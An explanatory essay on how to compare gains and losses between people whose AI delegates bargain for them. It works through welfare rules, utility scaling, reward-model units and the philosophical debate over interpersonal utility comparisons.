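# Comparing people's gains and losses when AI agents represent them

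## People, their AI delegates and the problem of comparing gains

An AI delegate is a software agent that acts for one person, its principal, in dealings with other people or their agents. It may haggle over a price, book an appointment or settle how to share something that several people want. When delegates reach a settlement, some principals usually do better than others, and anyone who wants to call the result fair, or good overall, has to compare one person's gain with another's. Economists were already arguing in the 1930s about whether such comparisons are possible. Delegates make them harder because each delegate pursues a score that is only a proxy for what its principal cares about, and nobody designed the scores of different delegates to be compared.

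### Ana, Ben and ten hours on a computer

Ana and Ben share a computer that is free for ten hours, and each has sent a delegate to settle who gets it. Three outcomes are on the table. X gives Ana all the hours, Y gives each of them five, and Z gives Ben all the hours. The two delegates score the outcomes like this:

| Outcome | Ana's hours | Ben's hours | Score of Ana's delegate | Score of Ben's delegate |
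|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 |

These scores are rewards. Developers train a delegate to maximise its reward, or a user instructs it to. The reward is meant to stand in for the principal's utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the principal always prefers the option with the higher expected number. The expected number is an average weighted by probability, so the function covers gambles as well as certain outcomes. If Ana's own utilities for X, Y and Z were 10, 6 and 0, she would prefer Y to a coin toss between X and Z, which is worth 5 to her. She would be indifferent between Y and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of X and a 40 per cent chance of Z, which is also worth 6.

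If we take the delegates' scores at face value for now, efficiency doesn't rule out any of the three outcomes. The usual test is Pareto-optimality, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative would make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Ana's score is highest at X, so any move from there would make her worse off. The same holds for Ben at Z. Moving from Y to X would lower Ben's score from 6 to 0, and moving from Y to Z would lower Ana's from 6 to 0.

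The efficiency test rules out leaving the machine idle for two hours and giving each delegate four, since both principals would do better under Y (assuming that more hours always score higher). It also rules out tossing a coin between X and Z, which many people would consider fair, because that gives the delegates expected scores of 5 and 4.5, while Y gives them 6 and 6. But the test doesn't settle what Ana and Ben disagree about, because none of the eleven ways to divide ten hours into whole hours is better than another for both people. The test is easy to accept, and settles so little, because applying it only requires checking whether each person's own score goes up or down, never weighing a rise for Ana against a fall for Ben.

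### Two rules for choosing

To get further, the delegates or some outside judge need a welfare function, a rule that turns everyone's utilities into one number for ranking outcomes. The economist Abram Bergson introduced the term in 1938 to state openly the value judgements on which talk of "maximum welfare" depends. Two such rules will recur. The sum rule adds up the utilities and comes from the utilitarian tradition, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham. The minimum rule, which economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls, ranks each outcome by the utility of whoever does worst in it.

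On the scores as given, X, Y and Z have sums of 10, 12 and 9 and minimums of 0, 6 and 0, so the sum rule and the minimum rule both pick Y, but for different reasons. The sum rule depends on the size of the gains and losses. Going from X to Y, Ana's delegate loses 4 points and Ben's gains 6, and going from Z to Y, Ben's delegate loses 3 and Ana's gains 6. The minimum rule depends only on the lowest score, which is 0 in both X and Z, so the higher score in each makes no difference.

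The two rules agree only because of these particular numbers. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives an example in which they disagree, though it uses the example for another purpose. Two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a road along the beach. The motorway is worth 6 to a car and the beach road 2, less a congestion penalty of 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road if both cars choose the same one. If the cars split up, they score 6 and 2, for a total of 8. If both take the motorway, they score 3 each, for a total of 6. The sum rule therefore favours splitting up, while the minimum rule favours both taking the motorway, because the worse-off car then gets 3 rather than 2. Both outcomes are Pareto-optimal.

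Left to themselves, the cars will end up in the jam, because each scores higher on the motorway whatever the other does: 3 against 2 if the other car is on it, 6 against 0 if it is not. Sourbut and colleagues treat this as a failure of cooperation. They measure welfare by the average score, which ranks outcomes exactly as the sum does when the number of people is fixed, and the jam yields an average of 3 when 4 was attainable. They add that their concepts do not depend heavily on the choice of welfare function. That may be true of the concepts, but whether this jam counts as a failure depends entirely on that choice. Under the minimum rule, the jam is the best possible outcome, and the cars reach it even though each considers only its own score.

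The same paper has a useful way to measure how much of a dispute is real conflict and how much is bad coordination. It compares the best average from any available outcome with the average if everyone could have their favourite outcome at once. The figures are 4 and 6 for the cars, and 6 and 9.5 for Ana and Ben. However skilled the delegates are, they can't close Ana and Ben's gap, because only one person can have all ten hours.

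### Whose gain, and by whose numbers

Two separate questions now stand between the score table and any claim that Y is fair.

One question is how to weigh Ana's gain against Ben's. The sum rule favours Y over X because Ben's delegate gains 6 points and Ana's loses 4. This makes sense only if a point on one scale is worth as much as a point on the other, and nothing so far supports that. One scale happens to stop at 10 and the other at 9, and multiplying all of a delegate's scores by the same positive number would not change its choices. The minimum rule has the same problem, because it treats the two 6s at Y as equally good for Ana and Ben, and neither delegate's scale gives a basis for comparing the two people.

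The other question would remain even if everyone agreed that the points were comparable. Y would then be an even-handed division by the delegates' scores, but those scores may not match its value to Ana and Ben, who live with the result. Suppose Ana has a single six-hour job that cannot be paused, so five hours are worthless to her. Her delegate never learned this and scored Y at 6, when her own utility for it is 0. If we correct only that score and take Ben's scores as his true utilities, the sums for X, Y and Z become 10, 6 and 9. Y had the highest sum by the delegates' scores and now has the lowest. The minimum rule can no longer rank the outcomes, because someone gets 0 in each of them.

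Sourbut and colleagues build this distinction into their definition of a delegation game, which has one set of actions and two sets of utilities over the results, one for the delegates who act and one for the principals who bear the consequences. Welfare can therefore be high in the delegates' game and low in the principals' game. They measure failure by the principals' "welfare regret", the best welfare the principals could have had minus what they got. With Ana's corrected number, and with welfare measured as the average, Y has a regret of 2 (5 at X minus 3 at Y), although it has none by the delegates' own scores.

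Sourbut and colleagues also show that the principals' regret can be arbitrarily large even when every delegate shares its principal's preferences exactly and responds as well as possible to what the others do. Each delegate can serve its own principal perfectly while the group does badly, much as the cars do badly when judged by the average.

Today's AI delegates are mostly language models that work from instructions and conversation, and they seldom have anything as explicit as a table of scores. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how well one group of such delegates captured their principals' preferences. Employees of the company each chatted for about five minutes with its model Claude about their reading, and an agent based on Claude then traded books for them. The employees also ranked ten books themselves. The agents' rankings agreed with their principals' on 61 per cent of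 pairs, where blind guessing would get about half. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for so short a conversation, which seems reasonable, but it also means that the agents had the preference backwards for roughly four pairs in ten. Agreement on rankings also doesn't show whether an agent knows how much its principal prefers one book to another, which is harder to infer and which the sum rule requires.

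Longer interviews would presumably help, but people may not want them. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), economists writing about AI agents as market participants, expect demand for such agents to depend partly on how users weigh the quality of decisions against the effort saved. Someone who delegates to save effort may knowingly accept an agent that only roughly represents their preferences.

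### Delegates in use, and why one AI for everyone is a different case

Such products are already on sale. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents a personal agent for the general public that can negotiate for its user, for example to lower a bill or sell a car for more. Bell's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026) reports that paying subscribers gained the option in November to have it make phone calls for them. Pine AI sells an agent that argues with companies by phone over bills, cancellations and complaints, according to Li and Shi's *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026); Li works at Pine AI. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators to strike binding deals with suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026).

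The supplier deals fit the pattern less well than the others because the principals are companies, and it is not obvious whose well-being a company's gain represents. In many of the consumer cases, the delegate still deals with a person or a firm's service desk. Markets with a delegate on each side exist mainly as experiments so far. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a marketplace among the company's staff, the organisers interviewed each participant separately and used the interview to set up that person's agent.

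Comparing gains between people who each have their own AI agent is a different problem from deciding how a single system should treat the various people it serves. A ride-hailing service faces the single-system problem when it decides which passenger waits, and a hospital's scheduling software faces it when it decides whose scan comes first. Those decisions are also hard. Suppose Ana and Ben's office had installed one scheduler for both of them. Its designer would have to write down an objective, perhaps Ana's score plus Ben's, or Ana's score plus twice Ben's. The designer might choose badly, and would know no better than anyone else how Ana's gains compare with Ben's. But Ana could find out what the weights were and complain to the person who set them, and both sets of scores would come from a designer who knew they would be added together.

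Nobody is in that position when people have separate delegates, the case Sourbut and colleagues model by pairing each principal with exactly one agent. Ana's delegate may come from one company and Ben's from another. Their scales come from different training and different conversations, and no one designed either scale with the other in mind. The bargaining, rather than anyone's decision, determines how much weight Ana's interests get relative to Ben's. The delegates may also be directly opposed, since each has the job of raising its own score, which means moving towards X for Ana's delegate and towards Z for Ben's.

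That opposition makes it hard to get the information needed for a comparison. In the set-up that Li and Shi study, the principal gives the agent private facts and limits that the other party never sees. In one of their test cases, the seller of a used car asks for $15,000 but would accept $12,000, and she tells her agent not to reveal that minimum. If the car sells for $13,000, she gets $1,000 more than her minimum, but the buyer does not know that. The seller also does not know how much more the buyer would have paid.

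## What a reward scale tells us and what it leaves open

Adding up the scores that the delegates gave X, Y and Z makes sense only if we know what the scores measure. The usual answer comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in the 1940s how to derive a person's utility function from the gambles they would accept. Numbers derived this way have an exact meaning for Ana and Ben separately, but they provide no basis for comparing the two.

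### Utilities from gambles

A lottery, in this theory, is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose Ana can rank any two lotteries over X, Y and Z, and her ranking meets three more conditions. Transitivity means that if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z. Continuity means that, with the same preferences, she would take some gambles between X and Z over Y, and would take Y over some others. Independence means that if she prefers one lottery to another, she still does when both are mixed with the same chance of some further prize. The theorem then says there is a utility function u such that Ana always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. If u fits her preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does.

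We can choose a and b freely because Ana's choices don't determine the numbers at the two ends of her scale. We can assign any number to her best outcome, X, and any lower number to her worst, Z. Her choices show that she is indifferent between Y and a 60 per cent chance of X, with Z otherwise. If X is 10 and Z is 0, then Y is 6. If X is 100 and Z is 50, then Y is 80.

The meaningful quantities are therefore ratios of differences within one person's scale. For Ana, the step from Z to Y is one and a half times the step from Y to X (6 against 4 on the first scale, 30 against 20 on the second). Temperature works the same way. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice the rise from 20 to 25, in Fahrenheit too, but 20 degrees is not "twice as hot" as 10. Similarly, we can't say that X is worth 10/6 as much as Y to Ana. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*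 point out that such ratios would need a privileged zero, which preferences alone don't supply.

Strictly speaking, even the ratios of differences describe how a person chooses between gambles. Someone who dislikes risk will demand a high chance of X before giving up a guaranteed Y, and that alone raises the number for Y. People disagree about whether the numbers also measure how strongly a person feels about the outcomes.

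The theorem gives us no way to compare one person's steps with another's. We can work out the relative sizes of Ana's steps from her choices between gambles, and likewise for Ben, but those choices don't show whether Ana's step from Z to Y is larger than Ben's step from X to Y.

### One set of preferences, three winners

Since any rescaled version of Ben's scores represents his preferences equally well, a rule that compares the two people fairly should not depend on which version his delegate happens to use. The sum rule does depend on it, and so does the minimum rule, though the two respond to different changes:

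| Change to the scores | Sums for X, Y, Z | Sum rule picks | Minimums for X, Y, Z | Minimum rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 12, 9 | Y | 0, 6, 0 | Y |
| Multiply Ben's by ten | 10, 66, 90 | Z | 0, 6, 0 | Y |
| Multiply Ana's by ten | 100, 66, 9 | X | 0, 6, 0 | Y |
| Add ten to each of Ben's | 20, 22, 19 | Y | 10, 6, 0 | X |
| Add ten to each of Ana's | 20, 22, 19 | Y | 0, 6, 9 | Z |

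Neither Ana's preferences nor Ben's change from row to row, so each would accept and refuse the same gambles throughout. Yet under each rule, each of the three outcomes wins in at least one row.

A factor much smaller than ten can change the winner. If one of Ben's points counts for k of Ana's, the sums are 10 for X, 6 + 6k for Y and 9k for Z, so Y wins only if k is between two-thirds and 2. Anyone who says that the sum rule favours an even split of the computer is assuming that k is in that range.

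Multiplying the scores leaves the minimum rule's choice unchanged here only because each person's worst outcome scores exactly 0. With other numbers, multiplying can change that choice too. But none of the changes in the table affects which outcomes are Pareto-optimal, because rescaling never turns a rise in someone's score into a fall.

### What each kind of comparison permits

The economist Amartya Sen turned this sort of calculation into a general method in 1970. He asked which changes to a table of scores preserve its real information, and required a welfare function to rank outcomes the same way before and after any such change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* likens these changes to switching from centimetres to inches. The more we believe we can compare between people, the fewer changes preserve the information, and the more welfare functions meet Sen's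 requirement.

The two most important kinds of comparison are of units and of levels. Comparing units means comparing one person's gain or loss with another's. Comparing levels means judging who is better off, for example whether Ana at Z is worse off than Ben at X. In the last column below, we assume that a rule also respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two outcomes using only the scores for those two outcomes.

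| What we can compare between people | Harmless changes | Welfare functions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Each person's scores times that person's own a, plus that person's own b | One named person's scores decide |
| Units only | The same a for everyone, but a separate b for each person | Sums, with or without weights |
| Levels only | Any increasing function, the same one for everyone | The score at some position, such as the lowest |
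| Units and levels | The same a and the same b for everyone | Both the sum and the minimum, and some rules between them |

The sum needs comparable units because of what happens in a move from one outcome to another. When we go from X to Y, the sum changes by Ana's change plus Ben's change. A constant added to all of Ben's scores cancels out, and a multiplier common to both people cannot turn a rise into a fall. A multiplier for Ben alone can. Comparable units also come close to forcing the sum on us. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, proved that only the plain sum meets four conditions together: it favours anything that helps someone and hurts nobody, it ranks two outcomes by the scores for those two alone, it ignores people's names, and it uses no comparison except of units. If we drop the condition about names, weighted sums come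 in as well, as Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, explains. (The economist John Harsanyi reached a weighted sum by a different route, from assumptions about risk.)

The minimum rule requires levels because applying it means identifying whoever is worst off. Squaring everyone's scores shows that it requires nothing more. Ana's scores become 100, 36 and 0, and Ben's become 0, 36 and 81. Squaring preserves the order of all six numbers, so the minimum rule still picks Y. But the sums are now 100, 72 and 81, so the sum rule picks X. If we know only who is better off than whom, the original and squared scores describe that equally well, and we have no basis for adding either set.

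However, comparable levels do not by themselves favour the badly off. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, set out the rules that remain if we ignore names and require that small changes in scores never cause jumps in the ranking. Each rule picks a position, such as the lowest, the middle or the highest, and ranks outcomes by the score of whoever occupies it. Ranking by the best-off person's score therefore meets these requirements just as well as ranking by the worst-off person's. To derive a rule that favours the worst-off, d'Aspremont and Gevers had to add a condition that excludes always siding with the best-off, and another that people who are indifferent should not affect the result. The rule they derived, leximin, ranks outcomes by the lowest score and breaks ties by the next lowest. In the earlier case where five hours are worthless to Ana and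 someone gets 0 in every outcome, leximin still picks X, where the other person has 10.

The choice of rules stays narrow even with both kinds of comparison. Blackorby and Bossert report a 1978 theorem by Deschamps and Gevers for groups of three or more. If a rule may compare both levels and units, and otherwise meets the conditions that d'Aspremont and Gevers used for leximin, it must be either leximin or a rule that follows the sum whenever the sums differ.

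Roberts gives an example of what this excludes. Suppose we judge that scores of 10 and 10 for two people are as good as 8 and 14. Rescaling both people's scores in the same way implies that 10 and 10 must also be as good as 6 and 18. Two points gained must therefore make up for each point lost however wide the gap becomes, so no rule of this kind can give inequality more weight as it grows. Such a rule also can't treat a poor society differently from a rich one, since adding a constant to everyone's score is supposed to change nothing. Rules that give extra weight to gains for people who are badly off in absolute terms also need a zero that means the same thing for everyone.

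### Why better measurement of each person does not help

The bleakest row of the table, where nothing is comparable, describes Ana's and Ben's delegates. It rests on a theorem Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. If there are at least three outcomes and we know only how each person ranks them, no rule can do all of the following: produce a consistent ranking for every possible set of preferences, respect unanimous preferences, rank any two outcomes by people's preferences between those two alone, and avoid making one person a dictator whose strict preferences always prevail.

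Arrow's theorem uses only rankings, which don't show whether Ana finds Y nearly as good as X. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities contain that sort of information, but Sen proved that Arrow's conditions still can't be met together if each person's utilities can be rescaled independently.

The proof uses Arrow's third condition, usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the choice between X and Y may depend on only two numbers per person. For Ana these are 10 and 6. But rescaling can turn 10 and 6 into any other pair in the same order. Dividing by 4 and subtracting 1.5 gives 1 and 0, and multiplying by 250 and subtracting 1,500 gives 1,000 and 0. Blackorby and Bossert write out the required a and b for the general case. Since the rule must treat all these versions alike, it can use only the fact that Ana's first number is larger than her second, which is just her ranking.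 Roberts explains that comparing two differences takes at least three outcomes, while independence allows only two at a time.

The computer example shows how the trouble then arises. Let W be the wasteful outcome in which the machine stands idle for two hours and each person gets four. Ana prefers X to Y and Ben prefers Y to X. A rule that favours neither person and ignores the labels of outcomes must rank X and Y equally, because its only information is that one person prefers each. It must also rank X and W equally, since Ana prefers X and Ben prefers W. It follows that Y and W rank equally. But both Ana and Ben prefer Y to W, so a rule that respects unanimity must rank Y higher. No rule can therefore be even-handed in this way and also respect unanimity. Arrow's theorem is stronger, because it replaces even-handedness with the weaker requirement that there be no dictator.

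One way out is to give up independence. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2023) examines the old claim that social choice requires comparisons of welfare between people. It concedes that the claim is false if read narrowly, but defends a broader version. The narrow version fails because some rules use no such comparisons and instead let the ranking of X and Y depend on something else, such as what each person gets if talks fail (as the Nash product does) or the best and worst available outcomes (as range normalisation does). The drawback is that adding or removing an option that nobody chooses can then change which of the others wins.

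### Where a delegate's numbers come from

All of this would matter less if the delegates' scales shared a unit. Whether they do depends on how developers produce the scores, and researchers who train agents usually start with the scores already given. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) notes that a standard game theory textbook starts from each player's preferences and treats payoffs as one way to represent them. The paper itself, written for researchers in reinforcement learning (training an agent by reward), fixes the representation at the outset. That is harmless for predicting what each agent will do, because every rescaled version gives the same prediction, but not for adding the payoffs of different agents.

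In the simplest case, a developer writes the reward by hand. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two commuters for whom a taxi costs 20 and takes 10, while a train costs 5 and takes 30. Suppose the units are dollars and minutes, and each commuter would pay 50 cents to save a minute. A developer who counts in dollars will score the taxi at −25 and the train at −20. Another who counts in minutes will score them at −50 and −40. Both delegates take the train and serve their principals equally well, but the sum rule gives the second commuter twice the weight of the first. Rădulescu and colleagues also doubt that people can always state such trade-offs, and give the example of a patient who must weigh the chance of a cure against side effects. If a principal can't say how much one concern matters to her relative to another,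 the developer has to guess, and the guess changes her delegate's preferences as well as the unit of its reward.

Developers can instead learn the reward from choices. They show a person pairs of options, record which one the person prefers, and fit a reward model, a program that predicts those preferences from a score for each option. The usual statistical form is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing X over Y is

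1 / (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y))),

where r is the reward. Only the gap between two rewards enters the formula, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. For that reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility.

The unit seems better grounded, because multiplying the rewards does change the predictions. If the rewards of two options differ by 1, the model predicts that the person will pick the better one 73 per cent of the time, and if they differ by 10, almost always. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) treats this as a flaw, since multiplying the rewards by ten does not change the order of preference, and suggests adding a parameter to absorb the scale. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the plain model, which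 lacks that parameter, from a more general one by setting the spread of the random noise to one, so the learned unit is the amount of noise in a person's choices.

The noise in someone's choices is a poor measure of how much an outcome matters to them. Suppose Ana answers her delegate's questions carefully and picks her preferred option 95 per cent of the time, while Ben answers between meetings and picks his 73 per cent of the time. The model will learn a reward gap between the two options of about 2.9 for Ana and 1 for Ben. Adding up their rewards would then give Ana nearly three times Ben's weight because she paid more attention. If someone always picks the better option, their choices reveal only the order of the options, so the reward scale has no unit.

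*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) offers a remedy for this problem. It gives each agent its own unknown noise parameter and first learns the agent's costs multiplied by that parameter. It then asks the agent to choose between allocations that come with different payments. Since the payments are known amounts of money, the agent's choices reveal the parameter, and dividing by it expresses every agent's costs in money. This gives a common unit, though a dollar may matter much more to one principal than to another.

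Without such a link, separate sets of choices cannot produce a shared scale. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that if people only ever compare poems with poems and code with code, the learned rewards give no basis for comparing a poem with a program. The same is true of principals. Ana's delegate learned from Ana's choices and Ben's from Ben's, and none of those choices compared an hour for Ana with an hour for Ben. Training a single model on everyone's answers would supply a common unit but lose the differences between people. *PEBS* (2026) describes people who rate answers from 0 to 100, some of whom spread their scores widely while others bunch them together or start from a different baseline. Pooling their scores yields a model of the average rater, which matches no individual. If Ana's and Ben's delegates both used that model, they would share a scale, but neither would represent its principal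 accurately.

When a delegate is built on a language model, its scores most likely come from asking the model for them. A developer can have the model interview Ana and then rate X, Y and Z for her. The unit depends on how the developer words the request, since "out of 10" and "out of 100" give different numbers for the same interview. Asking for the same range in every interview removes this discrepancy, but it doesn't establish that a 10 means as much for Ben as for Ana.

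How a scale is used also depends on the model. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), a language model and human annotators scored the same chatbot responses for harmfulness. The model's ordering matched the human consensus about as well as an individual annotator's did, with rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.82, but it placed the responses at different points on the scale. This evidence is indirect, because the model was judging harm and not a principal's wishes. Still, if two delegates run on different models, we have little reason to expect a 6 from one to mean the same as a 6 from the other, even when both get the order right. Delegates also often get the order wrong, as Anthropic's book-trading experiment showed.

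### Rescaling for training and rescaling for comparison

Developers routinely rescale rewards, and they judge the new scale by whether training goes smoothly, which has nothing to do with comparing people. In many training methods, the size of the rewards affects how far each update shifts the agent's behaviour. Very large rewards can make learning erratic and very small ones can make it slow, so developers often divide rewards by a measure of how widely they vary.

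Suppose Ana's developer divides her delegate's scores by ten for this reason, and Ben's developer, using a different method, leaves his unchanged. Ana's scores are now 1, 0.6 and 0, and Ben's are still 0, 6 and 9. The sums are 1, 6.6 and 9, so Z has the highest total. These are the same numbers as in the earlier case where Ben's scores were ten times larger, all divided by ten. Neither developer has made a mistake, and both delegates will bargain exactly as before. But if the platform that hosts them awards the computer by total reward, Ben gets all ten hours because of a setting that Ana's developer chose to make training stable.

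To justify using a rescaling to compare people, someone would have to argue that one point now stands for the same amount of benefit to Ana as to Ben. Smooth training is not evidence for that, and neither is the fact that both scales end up with the same range or variance.

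## Whether one person's gain can be compared with another's

Claiming that a point on Ana's scale is worth as much as a point on Ben's requires evidence from outside the two scales. Economists have argued for well over a century about whether such evidence could exist. Sceptics argued that it could not, and most later theories of comparison are attempts to answer them.

### The sceptical argument

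The English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in the 1870s that we can gauge feelings only by their effect on choices, much as we measure gravity by the swing of a pendulum. But for all we know, he wrote, one mind may be a thousand times more sensitive than another. If it is more sensitive to everything in the same proportion, its owner will make the same choices, so nobody can ever detect the difference. In terms of utility, multiplying a person's utility function by any positive number doesn't change the choices it describes. Jevons didn't think this damaged economics, because a buyer weighs the pleasure of a purchase only against his own other feelings.

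Most English economists in 1932 accepted that an extra pound means less to a rich person than to a poor one, and that moving money from rich to poor therefore raises total satisfaction. Lionel Robbins (1932) objected that they were relying on a law about one person, that each extra pound means less to someone than the one before, and had no justification for applying it to a comparison between two people.

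Robbins argued that we learn what people prefer by watching what they choose or by asking them, and that neither method shows how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. He concluded that such comparisons are "essentially normative", meaning that they express a convention or a value judgement and science can't confirm them.

Robbins supported the second premise by contrasting two disputes. If we disagree about whether A prefers one good to another at certain prices, we can ask A or watch what A chooses. If we disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, asking them does not help, because each may claim to be more satisfied. A blood test would not measure satisfaction either. Robbins then imagined someone who insists that members of his own caste get ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as members of a lower caste. He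 wrote that we could call this claim hateful but could not show that it was false.

Robbins was willing to assume that people are equally capable of satisfaction, and he believed that modern societies built on any other assumption would be unstable. He objected to presenting the assumption as a scientific finding, not to comparing people's gains. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), a reprint of a comment he published in 1938, he called the practical implications of his disagreement with a colleague "very slender".

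### How much of the argument survives

The first premise is too narrow if it limits the evidence to choices. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, borrow Kenneth Arrow's example of a sick person who would prefer to be well even when no available choice would make them well. Robbins avoids this problem by allowing questions as well as observation. But he dismisses bodily evidence too quickly, because we can measure something indirectly, as we do when we use a pendulum to measure gravity.

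Bodily evidence can't by itself show that two people are equally pleased. Suppose a scan gives the same reading for Ana and Ben when each gets five hours. To conclude that they are equally pleased, we have to assume that equal readings correspond to equal pleasure in different people. That assumption may well be reasonable, but no further reading could establish it.

The second premise holds up better. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* agrees that choice behaviour is not enough to fix how the strengths of different people's preferences compare. One class of choices is awkward for this premise, though. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, points out that someone deciding whether to start therapy, get an education or take an addictive drug is choosing between future selves with different personalities and tastes. People also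 look back and judge that they were happier at university than at school. In both cases they are comparing one psychology with another, and we usually think they can do it sensibly. Comparing Ana with Ben is a further step, because Ana's future self will remember being Ana and Ben won't. Pivato finds it plausible that people can take that step at least some of the time.

Robbins's conclusion goes further than his premises allow. Even if no test can settle whether Ana gains more than Ben, there may still be a fact that we can't discover. The same tests would fail to prove that Ben feels anything at all, yet hardly anyone thinks that believing in other people's feelings is a value judgement. Robbins also points out that different societies make different assumptions, but societies have disagreed about plenty of factual matters too.

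Some comparisons are also very hard to give up. Greaves and Lederman take it as given that either of them is better off than the average slave in ancient Rome was. They find it equally plain that a donor who gives $5 towards a mosquito net loses far less than the child who receives the net can expect to gain. The sceptical argument still requires anyone who compares two people to say what connects the observable facts about them to how well off they are. The replies to Robbins propose different connections.

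### Imagining being the other person

The economist John Harsanyi proposed comparing people's lives by imagining living them. Suppose a neighbour, Carla, agrees to judge between Ana and Ben. She ranks six situations: being Ana at X, Y or Z, with Ana's tastes, and being Ben at X, Y or Z, with Ben's. Philosophers call such a ranking a set of extended preferences. If Carla can also rank lotteries over the six situations, and her ranking meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, a single utility function covers both people's situations.

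Suppose she finds being Ben at X exactly as bad as being Ana at Z, since each then gets nothing. She finds being Ben at Z as good as a gamble with a 45 per cent chance of being Ana at X and a 55 per cent chance of being Ana at Z. If we keep Ana's scores at 10 for X, 6 for Y and 0 for Z, being Ben is worth 0 at X and 4.5 at Z. Ben's own choices between gambles put Y two-thirds of the way up his scale, so Y is worth 3. Each of Ben's points is therefore worth half of one of Ana's. The sums are 10 for X, 9 for Y and 4.5 for Z, so the sum rule picks X, which gives Ana all ten hours, while the minimum rule still picks Y.

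Arrow discussed a simpler version called extended sympathy. His judge only has to say whether it is better to be one person in one state or another person in another, for example Ana at Y or Ben at Z. Without gambles, such a ranking compares only levels, so it is enough to apply the minimum rule but not the sum.

Greaves and Lederman think that Carla can prefer being Ana to being Ben even though she can't be either. They argue that a preference about who to be makes sense in the same way as a deluded man's belief that he is David Hume, which is intelligible although it could not possibly be true. Carla doesn't have to forget who she is to have this preference, since people often prefer things that they know will not happen.

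The harder problem is that another neighbour might give different answers. Harsanyi thought that fully informed judges would agree. People's tastes have causes in their genes and upbringing, and he held that the same psychological laws govern everyone. If two judges disagree about whether a life of adventure is better than a quiet one, he thought, they should come to agree once the description of each life includes the tastes of the person living it and everything that caused those tastes.

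The philosopher John Broome rejected Harsanyi's argument because, he said, it confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. Greaves and Lederman retell one of his examples. Olga's upbringing led her to value learning above money, and Neil's led him to value money above learning. If we add the matching upbringing to the description of each life, Olga compares "a scholar's life with a scholar's upbringing and tastes" with "a banker's life with a banker's upbringing and tastes". She still prefers the scholar's, and Neil still prefers the banker's, because their own upbringings continue to shape their judgments.

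Disagreement of this kind can make a set of comparisons contradict itself. Take two outcomes, P and Q, and suppose that Ana and Ben each prefer P for themselves. Suppose also that everyone, including the two of them, would sooner be Ana in Q than Ben in P, and would sooner be Ben in Q than Ana in P. If we trust each person about their own life and follow the judges wherever they all agree, we get a circle:

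- Ana in P is better off than Ana in Q, because Ana prefers P.
- Ana in Q is better off than Ben in P, because everyone agrees.
- Ben in P is better off than Ben in Q, because Ben prefers P.
- Ben in Q is better off than Ana in P, because everyone agrees.

Harsanyi's principle of acceptance would prevent this by requiring anyone who imagines being Ben to rank Ben's situations as Ben does. But Greaves and Lederman see no reason why informed and rational people must obey it. Olga might think so little of a banker's values that she would want them frustrated even if they were her own.

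They consider two ways to force agreement. One is to require that a rational judge's preferences never go against the facts about who is better off. The principle of acceptance then follows, but it also follows that whenever two rational judges disagree about two lives, neither life is better than the other, and they aren't equally good either. This is unwelcome because in a country of any size, someone will disagree about almost every pair. The other way is to require rational preferences to match those facts exactly. The theory is then circular, because it explains being better off by rational preferences and rational preferences by being better off.

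Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, challenges the proposal differently, by asking whose extended preferences are supposed to count. A bystander might prefer to be Jill rather than Ira because Jill is nobler, which has nothing to do with who is better off. If the bystander instead prefers Jill's position because she seems better off, the preference already depends on a comparison and can't be the basis for one. Psychology can roughly explain how people acquire their tastes, but Hausman argues that no evidence links those tastes, and the state of the world, to an impersonal measure of how well satisfied each person is.

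These critics object to the theory that a person's well-being consists only in getting what he or she prefers, and none of them concludes that comparing people's well-being is impossible. Greaves and Lederman still hope to rescue the theory by other means, perhaps by treating the strength of a desire as a basic fact that we can compare between people. Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, takes the failure to refute the view that preferences are our only source of information about well-being. Hausman argues that the theory permits only one method of comparison, which gives everyone's best conceivable outcome one value and everyone's worst another. He finds the results so implausible that he gives up the theory. Weintraub, in a reply also called *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, disputes his case for that method. She adds that if a theory of well-being must yield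 ethically acceptable comparisons, other plausible theories may fail too.

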